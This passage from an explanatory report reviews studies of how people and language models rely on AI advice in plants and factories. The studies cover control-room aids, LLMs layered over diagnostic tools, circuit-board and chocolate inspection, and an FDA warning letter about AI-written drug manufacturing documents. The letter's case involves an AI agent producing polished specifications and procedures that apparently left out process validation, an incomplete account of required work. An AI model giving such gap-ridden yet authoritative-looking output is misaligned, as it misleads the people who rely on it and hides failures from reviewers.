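AFIRA was not AI in the modern sense. A newer study, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used an aid that was, in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. The researchers divided them equally into four groups and analysed the data of 87:

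- Group 1 (22 people) had an ordinary alarm system and procedures on paper.
- Group 2 (23) had an alarm system that put the important alarms first.
- Group 3 (21) had the same alarm system and could open the procedures on screen.
- Group 4 (21) had all of this and the AI.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) explains how the AI works. A probability model built from expert knowledge detects a fault, often before the first alarm, and selects the steps of the procedure that apply. If a step requires a precise setting, such as a valve position, a second model calculates it. That model was trained by trial and error on the process (reinforcement learning), so its reasoning is hard to inspect. As a safeguard, the screen shows its exact value only if that value lies within the range of reasonable values given by the probability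 model. Otherwise it shows only the range. The operator then decides whether to follow the suggestion and makes the adjustment by hand.

Each participant dealt with three faults. Groups 3 and 4 had the same alarms and procedures, so comparing them isolates the effect of the AI.

In the easiest scenario, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed and the operator had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. The group with AI acted sooner and restored the pressure faster. It also had fewer alarms to deal with and opened fewer procedures. Almost everyone in both groups succeeded, so the group with AI did not fail less often.

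In the medium-difficulty scenario, the main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and meanwhile reduce the power of the methanol pump to keep the pressure from falling too far. The group with AI was again faster at every stage and had fewer alarms, and the consequences for the tank were less serious. The proportion of people who failed did not differ significantly between the groups.

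This group also set the pump closer to the value in the written procedure, but the accuracy scores need some caution because Amazu and colleagues entered zero for six missing values across the study. The score is the squared distance from the correct value, so each of those zeros counts as a perfect result.

The hardest scenario was a cooling fault that only a colleague out in the plant could repair. The operator had to keep the reactor from overheating until 18 minutes were up, during a flood of alarms. The group with AI acknowledged significantly more alarms than the group without it, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other nine measures. If the ten tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if the AI had no effect.

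Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the data of all the groups to estimate each group's chance of success. For the hardest scenario the models disagree:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

According to the Bayesian network, people did best with prioritised alarms and paper procedures, and the AI made things slightly worse, but according to the regression, every addition helped. The regression's ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has a single coefficient for the group number. This pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall from group 1 to group 4 and makes a peak at group 2 hard to reproduce. However, each Bayesian estimate is based on little more than 20 people, and the direct comparison of failures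 in groups 3 and 4 was not significant (p = 0.18). It is therefore unclear from the study whether the AI helped or harmed in the hardest scenario.

### Why the study says little about over-reliance

Neither Amazu and colleagues nor Abbas and colleagues describe any case where the AI gave wrong advice. The study therefore measures the benefit of good support. It can't show how many people would have followed a bad suggestion, which the Berlin experiments measured.

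Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal and measured human error as the distance between the suggestion and the operator's own setting. This measure would have hidden over-reliance, because an operator who copied a dangerously wrong value would have received a perfect score.

In the hardest scenario, having the AI did not detectably help operators. Amazu and colleagues conclude from this scenario that operators should not rely too much on such systems. That advice is sensible, but the result doesn't support it, because there was no sign that anyone relied on the AI too much.

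What the operators knew about the plant, which researchers call situation awareness, provides some indirect evidence of over-reliance. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that the AI support improved performance and reduced mental workload, but that situation awareness may decrease as operators become overly dependent on the AI. Abbas and colleagues, who analysed 47 participants with and without the AI, contradict themselves on this point. Their detailed results show lower awareness in the group with AI, but their conclusion reports an increase. They are also inconsistent about which group performed better overall.

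If awareness does fall, that would be concerning, because an operator who has lost track of the tank pressure is less likely to notice a wrong suggestion. But lower awareness is not the same as over-reliance, because when the advice is always right, an operator loses nothing by following it quickly and ignoring the rest of the screen.

Using eye tracking, Abbas and colleagues found that participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the full procedures, but individuals differed a good deal. Some followed only the AI, some used only the procedures, and some compared the two. Only people who consulted something other than the AI could have caught a wrong suggestion, and a fourth scenario containing one would have shown whether they did.

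### From students to experienced operators

Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who operate such systems. They see the short duration of their experiments as a bigger limitation, because habits that develop over months or years in a plant have to develop within hours in a laboratory. They suspect the experiments understate how much manual skill people lose.

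In the Berlin simulation, people were no more careless after 20 correct diagnoses from the aid than after 5. A fault occurred every six or seven minutes, so the 20 diagnoses took two hours. In a plant with one such fault a week, they would take almost five months. This finding about trust can't be extended to an operator who has seen 500 correct diagnoses.

Checking was also unusually easy, because every reading took one click and the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. Even so, students with an aid made 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the hardest. In a real plant, a check can mean opening a pump or waiting hours for a laboratory result, so operators there probably check less than the students did.

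Other differences suggest that experienced operators would be less likely than students to over-rely on the aid. They know how their plant normally behaves and may notice that a diagnosis doesn't fit before they open any screens. They also have more to lose than a student who is paid €70 regardless of what happens to the imaginary crew. Experience does not reliably prevent complacency, though, since the 2010 review found it in experts as well as novices.

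The participants' inexperience probably exaggerates the benefit of the AI in the formaldehyde study. Abbas and colleagues describe them as non-expert students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms. Such people gain a lot from a screen that shows which valve to adjust and by how much. An operator who has handled the same nitrogen failure a dozen times would gain less.

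## Language models that combine the outputs of diagnostic tools

The students in the Berlin simulation could open the readings behind a diagnosis with one click. In some newer maintenance systems, a specialised tool still reads the sensors and identifies a likely fault, such as a damaged bearing. A language model then combines that diagnosis with alarms, manuals, repair records and colleagues' notes, and writes a single recommendation. If the screen shows only the recommendation, the technician can't tell whether it agrees with the tool's diagnosis.

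*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that works inside companies' maintenance software. Ordinary code first condenses work orders, meter readings, alerts and lists of known failures. A language model then rates the machine as normal, in need of attention or lacking data, and recommends what to do. The researchers tried the system on about 1,500 assets at 14 sites. It produces a summary in 15 to 30 seconds, while practitioners estimated that gathering the same information by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes. An engineer doing that work by hand might notice a reading that doesn't fit, so automating it may remove some checking.

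O'Donncha and colleagues measured whether the ratings matched fixed rules, and used other language models to check whether the data supported each statement. These models judged fewer than 1% of statements unsupported. However, a summary can accurately reflect an alert that is itself wrong, and the researchers do not report whether the machines had the faults. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, had language models call existing diagnostic tools and found that results varied widely between models. How reliably a model called the tools mattered more than its size.

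### Three calls per case

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether the combined answer is any better than the tool's own, using seven language models and cases from five public datasets. Four of the models are American (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google) and three are Chinese (Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 and GLM-5.3).

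| Dataset | Contents | Cases | Where the outside diagnosis came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | Bearings with artificial damage | 72 | Kim, or a diagnostic tool |
| Paderborn | Healthy and damaged bearings in an electric drive | 87 | Kim, or a diagnostic tool |
| XJTU-SY | Bearings that ran until they failed | 88 | Kim, or a diagnostic tool |
| Tennessee Eastman | A simulated chemical plant | 150 | Mainly a diagnostic tool |
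| Lam 9600 | A commercial machine that etches semiconductor wafers | 20 | Kim |

Where Kim supplied the diagnosis, it could be wrong on purpose. The tools made their own mistakes.

Each model received every case three times. The first call contained only the evidence, and the second repeated it word for word. The third added one sentence with the outside diagnosis.

The repeat is necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently the second time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Suppose that a model diagnoses 100 cases correctly and gets 12 of them wrong after bad advice. If it also gets 5 wrong when asked again without advice, the advice accounts for only about 7. Kim therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

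effect of wrong advice = share of correct answers lost after the advice − share lost on the plain repeat

In the wafer data, for example, three of the models gave a total of 23 correct diagnoses. Wrong advice overturned six of these diagnoses, and none of those six changed on the repeat.

### The combination did worse than the tool

Kim's main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that dates from 1993. The language models received a numerical summary of 52 process variables and had to choose between normal operation and five faults, such as the loss of a feed or a sticking cooling-water valve. The diagnostic tool was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which Kim had fitted to 300 other runs. Kim fixed the procedure before the test. The average results for the seven models were:

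- language model alone: 64.67%
- language model with the tool's diagnosis: 77.43%
- tool alone: 83.33%
- a perfect chooser between the two: 92.76%

The perfect chooser is imaginary. It picks the right diagnosis whenever either the language model alone or the tool has it.

A plant that already had the diagnostic tool would lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy by adding the language model, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool's diagnosis raised the language model's accuracy by almost 13 points. Kim therefore recommends comparing a combined system with its best single part, not only with the language model alone. The same rule makes sense when people work with AI. Kim cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

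The size of the loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.0 points. In the bearing data, 22 comparisons had enough data, and the combination was reliably worse than the better of its two parts in three, reliably better in one and not clearly different in the other 18.

A plant would use one model, not an average of seven, so the individual scores matter too. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 83.3% of runs alone, the same as the tool, and its score did not change with the tool's advice. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in only 53% of runs alone but reached 84.0% with the advice, one run more than the tool. Neither model was good at separating the tool's good advice from its bad advice. Opus ignored every correction the tool offered, and Sonnet accepted nearly everything, right or wrong.

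The 92.76% probably overstates what a better chooser could gain in a typical plant, because Kim selected whichever of two candidate tools left the language models more mistakes to correct. Kim did this because choosing can only be tested where there are disagreements.

### Correct advice ignored, wrong advice accepted

Seven models and 150 runs make 1,050 cases. Kim's counts show what happened to each.

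| Who was right before the advice | Cases | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the tool | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

When only the tool was right, the language models did not adopt its answer in 140 of 295 cases (47%). When only the language model was right, it changed its answer to a wrong one in 15 of 99 cases (15%). Overall, the combination corrected 87 of the tool's wrong answers but got 149 cases wrong that the tool alone had right.

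The more common fault was therefore that the language model relied too little on the diagnostic tool. A technician who trusts the model's summary then makes the same mistake. In one of Kim's examples, the tool correctly identified a change in the composition of a feed. Qwen 3.8 diagnosed the loss of a different feed, and kept that diagnosis after receiving the tool's. A technician who saw only the combined answer would look for the wrong problem. This would be a commission error, even though the plant's diagnostic tool was correct.

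Of the 237 wrong combined answers, 149 (63%) contradicted a correct diagnosis from the tool. Showing the technician both answers would have revealed the conflict in all 149 cases. It would not have shown which answer was right, because the tool was wrong in 87 of the other cases where the two differed.

Kim's prompt may have caused some of the under-reliance. Kim told the models to use only the evidence and a fixed description of the plant, and introduced the tool's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence". Taken literally, these instructions leave the diagnosis with no role, so Opus may simply have obeyed them. Kim acknowledges that the label may have encouraged models to discount the advice. Kim also didn't tell the models that the tool was right five times out of six, which they needed to know to judge how much to trust it.

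Kim tried two other prompts. One told the models to weigh both fallible sources and not to defer automatically to either. The models accepted less wrong advice (6 cases) but ignored more correct advice (161 cases), and accuracy fell to 76.1%, though this drop could be due to chance. The other prompt also reminded each model of its own earlier diagnosis. The models then accepted no wrong advice, but they ignored 215 of the 295 corrections and accuracy fell to 72.2%. A warning against over-reliance can evidently reduce overall accuracy. None of the prompts included the tool's track record.

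Language models can also rely too much on tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted the tools' outputs. The models adopted the corrupted answer in 68% of cases when it came from a search tool, 40% when it came from another AI agent and 36% when it came from a program that runs code. They often did so on questions they could answer correctly without the tool. In Kim's bearing comparisons, neither over-reliance nor under-reliance dominated. A company therefore can't assume which way its own system will err.

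### The best part depends on the mix of cases

Overall accuracy hides a serious weakness in Kim's tool. It diagnosed a fault in 14 of the 25 runs in which the plant was healthy. Separating healthy runs from faults gives a different picture:

| | Healthy runs recognised | Faults correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 44% | 91% |
| Language model alone | 95% | 59% |
| Combination | 90% | 75% |

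Only one run in six was healthy in this test. If the rates stayed the same and more than about 26% of cases were healthy, the combination would be more accurate overall than the tool. Healthy cases may be rare for a system that runs only after a serious alarm, but they will be the majority for one that reviews every machine each morning.

Kim's rule still holds, but "best" has to mean best on the cases the plant gets, with false alarms and wrongly diagnosed faults counted separately. The test is cheap, since all the language-model calls in the study cost about $426, but a plant would also need past cases with a known cause.

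### Better evidence and more reasoning

On the CWRU bearings, Kim tested whether better evidence helps a model keep a correct diagnosis. The basic evidence described the vibration in general terms, such as the energy in each frequency band. The better evidence added the physics of bearings. A damaged spot on the outer ring causes a small shock each time a ball rolls over it, and engineers can calculate the rate of these shocks from the bearing's dimensions and speed. In one case the calculated rate for the outer ring was 107.3 shocks per second and the nearest peak in the vibration was at 108.4, which points to damage there.

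The models then read that an engineer who had inspected the equipment suspected a different fault. With the basic evidence, this wrong advice overturned 34% of correct diagnoses on average, after subtracting the changes on the repeat. With the better evidence, it overturned 9.5%. Kim compared only cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with both versions of the evidence, so the improvement isn't just a result of more correct initial diagnoses. Six of the seven models improved, and GLM-5.3 stayed the same.

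The improvement seems to have come from the new physical information rather than a tidier layout. When Kim only grouped the Tennessee Eastman measurements by part of the plant, the models were no better at resisting wrong advice. On the XJTU-SY bearings, better evidence cut the share of faults that models missed from 48% to 0.6%, but it raised the share of healthy bearings they declared faulty from 26% to 87.5%. With that many false alarms, a maintenance team would soon stop believing the system.

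The main test used a low setting for reasoning effort. Kim repeated it with four of the models at a high setting, which raised their accuracy by 5.2 points without the tool but by only 2.2 points with the tool's advice. The smaller increase could be due to chance. The four models still ignored about half of the tool's corrections. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because Opus typically used no additional reasoning even at the high setting.

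### From a diagnosis to a repair

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on deciding what a technician should do once a fault is known. The researchers generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions, most with four options, from 118 rules in which experts had linked abnormal readings to the causes and repairs a technician should check. The equipment is mainly the kind found in large buildings. Air handling units account for 58% of the questions, and the rest include boilers, chillers, pumps and compressors.

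The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 73.6% across the 16 types of equipment. With ten options per question, it scored 59.8%, and below 35% on pumps and cooling towers, which are common in process plants. Newer models may do better, since Kim's panel already included later versions from the same companies.

De Silva and colleagues also reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above" became "below", and added "None of the above" as an option. The original answer no longer followed from the readings, but Opus still chose it 63% of the time. No model chose "None of the above" in more than 24% of cases. Some causes, such as a faulty sensor, could explain both a reading that is too low and one that is too high, but the researchers checked the altered questions by hand. The result suggests that the models often recognised the general form of a rule without working out what the readings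 implied.

Rewording had a less visible effect than in the test by Damarla and Zhu, where a small model's accuracy halved. Opus scored about 60% on the ten-option questions both before and after the changes, but it answered only 48% of the questions correctly in both versions. A technician who asked the same question twice in different words could get one right answer and one wrong one, and the average score would not show this.

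Nine engineering practitioners, most of whom worked in operations or monitoring, answered 40 of the questions without help and averaged 45%. The best language model scored 80% on the same 40. Such engineers would do better on average by following that model, but they would often be unable to tell when it was wrong.

The human score may be unfairly low. On 12 of the 40 questions, none of the nine practitioners chose the official answer, although the experts had rated all 12 as entry-level. Random guessing would have led to this on about three questions. Either the practitioners shared some misconceptions, or the official answers partly reflect how the experts happened to write their lists.

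### Missing: technicians at work

Neither Kim nor De Silva and colleagues observed technicians using AI recommendations to repair real machines. Kim's study involved no people, and the practitioners in *DiagnosticIQ* never saw the models' answers. A technician in a plant can open the pump, listen to the bearing or ask the previous shift, and so may catch errors that could not be caught in a multiple-choice test. But a busy technician may accept the first plausible repair. The IBM system has real users, who sometimes overruled it, mainly because they knew about local conditions or planned changes. O'Donncha and colleagues do not report how often this happened or how often the users were right.

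## Factory inspectors working with AI defect detection

Inspectors are easier to study than maintenance technicians because they make hundreds of similar decisions in a shift and researchers can show all of them the same images. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) did this with employees of a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The factory makes electronics, so it isn't part of the process industries, but the job resembles vial inspection. In both, a person looks at items one at a time, sees an AI's verdict on each, and accepts or rejects the item.

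### The task and the two groups

All 56 people available on one shift took part, including production workers, quality engineers and team leaders. They knew the products and had experience in quality control. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, or about ten seconds per board. On 28 of the boards, a component was missing, wrong or faulty. Siemens supplied the ground-truth label, faultless or defective, for each board. Participants could compare each board with a photograph of a faultless one, as in their normal work.

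The AI had learned from 200 other photographs, all of faultless boards. It measured how closely a new photograph resembled them and gave a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them.

The final analysis covers 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Of these, 22 were randomly assigned to see only the score. The other 26 also saw a heatmap, a coloured layer over the photograph that was brightest where the board differed most from a faultless one. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between the groups should come from the heatmap.

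### Detection rate and balanced accuracy

The detection rate here is the share of the 28 defective boards that a worker rejected. It ignores good boards, so an inspector who rejected everything would score 100%. When defects are uncommon, ordinary accuracy can be high even if an inspector misses all of them. An inspector who approved all 200 boards would be right about 172 of them, or 86%.

Balanced accuracy avoids both problems by giving good and defective boards equal weight:

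balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

Both of these careless inspectors would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. If every score below 90 counts as a rejection, the AI approved 169 of the 172 good boards and rejected 26 of the 28 defective ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore ½ × (98.3% + 92.9%), or 95.6%.

Neither measure distinguishes between serious and minor defects. This made sense at Siemens, which considers all of these defects equally bad. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* explains that drug companies sort theirs into categories such as critical, major and minor, with a separate limit for each. A vial inspection therefore needs a detection rate for each category, because good results on scratched caps could otherwise hide poor results on cracks.

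### Worse than the AI alone

The table shows the average results. The workers' figures in the last two columns follow from their average rates.

| | Detection rate | Balanced accuracy | Defects missed (of 28) | Good boards rejected (of 172) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.9% | 95.6% | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with the score | 82.0% | 88.6% | about 5 | about 8 |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.3% | about 2 | about 1 |

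On its own, the AI would have made 5 mistakes on 200 boards. Experienced workers who saw its score made about 13, while those who had a heatmap made about 3. Both groups took roughly five seconds per board.

The heatmap raised the detection rate by 11 points, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 18.4 according to the published version. This estimate leaves out one worker with a heatmap, because the researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who did far worse than the rest of their group. With that worker included, the gain in detection shrinks to 8.6 points and is no longer statistically significant, although the gain in balanced accuracy still is.

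The Siemens experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the bare score helped, though it probably did. Senoner and colleagues gave the same task to 430 people recruited online, who caught 53.6% of the defects without AI, 66.4% with the score and 77.7% with the heatmap. The bare score was an improvement over no AI, but it fails Kim's test, which compares a person and an AI working together with the better of the two alone, because the AI alone caught 92.9%. In a review of medical research, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of 87 studies that compared people with and without AI reported positive outcomes, but that comparison can't reveal a loss like the one at Siemens.

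### Most mistakes came from rejecting correct verdicts

The paper reports the two rates needed to judge reliance, both of which measure how often workers overruled the AI. The approximate counts are calculated from the size of each group.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts followed | 13.6% (15 of 110) | 3.1% (4 of 130) |
| Correct verdicts rejected | 6.5% (279 of 4,290) | 1.4% (71 of 5,070) |

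Under-reliance caused about 95% of the mistakes in the group shown only the AI's score. These workers followed wrong verdicts at a higher rate than they rejected correct ones, but the AI was right about 195 of the 200 boards, so they had 39 chances to reject a correct verdict for every chance to follow a wrong one. When they overruled the AI, they were wrong three times out of four.

The workers even approved defective boards that the AI had flagged. A typical worker let through five defects. Each worker followed a wrong AI verdict less than once on average, so the AI had missed at most one of the five and flagged the rest. These workers wrongly cleared about one in six of the defects the AI caught, compared with 4% for the inspectors in the vial example at the start.

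A likely reason is that a low score doesn't show where the problem is. A worker who searches the whole board for a few seconds and finds nothing has to decide whether to trust the score or their own inspection. The heatmap narrows the search to one or two components.

A general warning not to rely too much on the AI would probably have harmed this group. At best it could have prevented less than one mistake per worker, and it might have added to the 13 or so caused by relying on the AI too little. The balance between these two kinds of mistake would change if the AI became less accurate. If workers overruled it at the same rates, those with the bare score would do better than the AI alone once it misjudged more than 7% of boards, compared with 2.5% in the experiment. For workers with the heatmap, the threshold is about 1.4%.

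The heatmap group and the AI had almost identical detection rates but missed different defects. On average, these workers caught nearly all of the two defects the AI had missed, but approved about two that it had flagged. If the factory had rejected every board that either the worker or the AI rejected, and the workers had behaved the same way, hardly any defects would have got through and about four good boards would have been rejected. With only the score, the same rule would have rejected about 11 good boards.

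All the evidence about wrong AI verdicts comes from three good boards that the AI flagged and two defective boards that it passed. In addition, 14% of the boards were defective, which Senoner and colleagues acknowledge is more than the workers would normally see. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about inspectors who rarely find a defect.

### Do explanations help people judge, or just persuade them?

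Earlier research gave reason to expect that the heatmap would make workers more gullible. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an AI about as accurate as the participants helped them with tasks from three datasets. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not improve the joint performance of people and AI.

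Newer studies outside factories had similar findings. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overruled the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those cases, close to the proportion at Siemens. More detailed advice and explanations led participants to follow the AI more often but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's two leading answers helped people when the AI was right and gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

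An explanation that only persuades people to accept the AI's verdicts can still improve results if the AI is better than they are. That could account for much of the gain at Siemens, because most of it came from workers accepting correct verdicts. It can't account for all of the gain, because persuasion alone would have led workers to reject fewer wrong verdicts, and those with the heatmap rejected more (96.9% against 86.4%). The people recruited online also rejected more wrong verdicts with the heatmap (79.1% against 65.8%).

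Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions when it helps the person verify the answer, which would reconcile the findings. A heatmap makes verification easy on a circuit board because the worker can compare the marked component with the same place on the reference photograph.

Senoner and colleagues also ran an experiment in which such a check was much harder. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either the AI's score alone or the score and a heatmap. Healthy chests vary from patient to patient, so no reference image can show whether a verdict is right. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without it. With the heatmap, they followed 82.1% of the AI's correct verdicts, up from 72.4%, and overruled 50.8% of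 the wrong ones, down from 57.7%. The second change may be due to chance, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues found and is the opposite of the result at Siemens.

This is consistent with Fok and Weld's condition but doesn't test it, because the two experiments also differed in AI accuracy, setting and profession. Researchers often can't tell which of several differences between studies matters. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found contradictory results on whether people defer to AI too readily. They attributed the contradictions to poor task descriptions and too little testing with the intended users.

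If the condition is right, explanations should help more with some plant tools than with others. A mark on the image of a vial shows the inspector where to look for a crack. A soft sensor could list chamber pressure as the main influence on its moisture estimate, but the operator would still need a laboratory test to check the estimate.

### Wrong verdicts and misplaced marks on chocolate

Recent work on industrial inspection has focused more on the systems than on the people using them. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) combines heatmaps, recommendations and written reports for surface defects, and evaluates how well the model performs on degraded images. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) consulted car, aerospace and coatings companies about how inspectors and AI should work together, but left evaluating their design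 for later. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) takes the Siemens heatmaps as an example and adds explanations written by a language model, but it measures how well people feel they understand the heatmap and how much they trust it, which does not establish whether they detect the defect.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how factory inspectors of medicines, food, steel or glass respond to wrong AI verdicts. The closest evidence comes from *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), which describes two experiments in a simulated chocolate factory, each with 30 people from a university's volunteer pool.

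In the second, better controlled experiment, participants had five seconds to decide whether any of the 81 chocolate bars in a mould had a small fracture. Before each image, they saw a message with the AI's verdict on whether the chocolate was faulty. In half of the trials, a red box also marked any fault the AI reported. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves, so they could choose every mistake.

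| AI verdict | Position of the box | Errors with verdict only | Errors when boxes were available |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", correct | On the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| "Faulty", correct | On an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| "Okay", wrong | No box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| "Faulty", wrong | On an intact bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| "Okay", correct | No box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. A well-placed box almost eliminated errors, but a misplaced one nearly doubled them, even though the AI's verdict was correct. Participants looked at the misplaced box, saw an intact bar and often declared the whole mould okay. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without a box.

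These participants did check the explanation, and it was easy to check, but they verified only the box. If the bar inside it is intact, the box is wrong, but the fault may still be in any of the other 80 bars. A mark can quickly confirm a defect but can't rule one out elsewhere, so Fok and Weld's condition has to refer to the answer itself.

Across all trials, the boxes still cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%. At the error rates in the table, they would reduce missed faults as long as fewer than about 55% of the boxes on faulty moulds were misplaced. These figures may not apply to a real production line, since two thirds of the moulds in the trials were faulty and the AI's output was right only 70% of the time.

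An average of this kind can also mislead if the misplaced boxes are concentrated in one type of fault. If a model regularly marks the wrong place for a fracture that appears only after a change of supplier, for example, inspectors could miss more than half of those fractures while their overall results improve. Developers seldom provide the data to detect this. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), papers on industrial inspection mostly present heatmaps that highlight "the right region", without checking whether the highlighted pixels determine the model's prediction. A plant that buys such a system would have to measure for itself how often the marks are in the right place for each type of defect.

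## Drug manufacturing documents written by AI, and the rules on human review

Drug companies have to put in writing what counts as a defect. A specification lists the tests a product must pass, a procedure describes how to do a job, and a master production record is the template that operators fill in for every batch. If AI leaves a test out of these documents, nobody does that test on any batch, and the batch records still look complete.

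In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI for all three. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*. The compliance consultant Asa Waldstein considers it the first to go into detail about AI in quality systems.

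### What FDA found at Purolea

The company, Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators spent three days there in October 2025. The owner told them the firm used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) to help it comply with FDA regulations, according to the warning letter that followed, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The firm had used the agents to create specifications, procedures and production records, and had not properly reviewed the results.

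The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without validating the manufacturing process. In FDA's paraphrase, the owner replied that the firm was unaware of the requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required". The public version of the letter redacts details about the agent and includes neither the owner's prompts nor the documents, so it is unclear whether the owner asked about validation or what the agent would have answered.

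Process validation means collecting evidence that a process reliably makes an acceptable product, including the units nobody tests. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides the work into three stages. For a skin cream, a company would first work out how mixing speed, temperature and time affect how evenly the active ingredient spreads. It would then make full-scale batches under normal conditions and take samples from the top, middle and bottom of the tank. After that, it would keep comparing results from routine production to detect changes in the process. FDA's *Process Validation Requirements for Drug Products and Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* explains that the agency doesn't prescribe a number of batches, but normally expects a company to complete the first set before selling the product. Exceptions include some drugs with a very short shelf life.

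Testing the finished product can't replace this. Suppose poor mixing leaves 1% of the tubes in a batch with too little of the active ingredient, and the laboratory tests ten tubes. The chance that at least one of the ten is weak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, so such a batch would pass about nine times out of ten.

For the missing validation, FDA cited section 211.100 of its drug manufacturing regulations (21 CFR 211.100), which requires written procedures designed to ensure that a drug has the identity, strength, quality and purity it is supposed to have. The word "validation" appears in section 211.110 instead, and FDA bases the requirement on both sections together. An owner who read only section 211.100 could have missed the requirement too, although validation is basic knowledge in the industry.

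### Why a missing requirement is hard to notice

A missing validation step is harder to notice than a false statement. If a procedure tells operators to heat the cream to 95°C, a chemist may remember that the active ingredient breaks down at 60°C. Even if nobody notices the error on paper, the first batch may come out visibly wrong. To find a missing validation step, the reader has to know independently what the documents should contain and check that it is all there. The omission doesn't show up in production either, because the process runs the same way whether or not anyone has validated it.

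In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a blog post for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association, Hubmayr argues that reviewers relax when a document looks complete and authoritative, and that a polished procedure can omit validation without any sign that something is missing. When a person who knows little about drug manufacturing writes a procedure, vague steps or wrong terms often reveal the lack of knowledge. A language model can produce a set of documents with correct terms and tidy numbering that still has a large gap in it.

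Hubmayr calls this automation bias. The term fits the owner, who seems to have relied on the agent's output instead of searching the regulations. But FDA found that Purolea had failed to review the documents at all, so the case doesn't show a reviewer becoming careless. The owner's mistake was closer to that of the Berlin students who assumed there was no fault because there was no alarm.

The violation was the failure to review the AI-written documents, which would have been a violation even if every sentence in them had been correct. FDA did not identify a false statement in any of them. Kalie Richardson, an attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), called the material "completely inaccurate", which goes further than FDA's letter.

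### The quality unit's duty and FDA's demands

Section 211.22(c) makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* makes no distinction by author, so a procedure written by a language model needs the same approval as one written by a consultant or a new employee.

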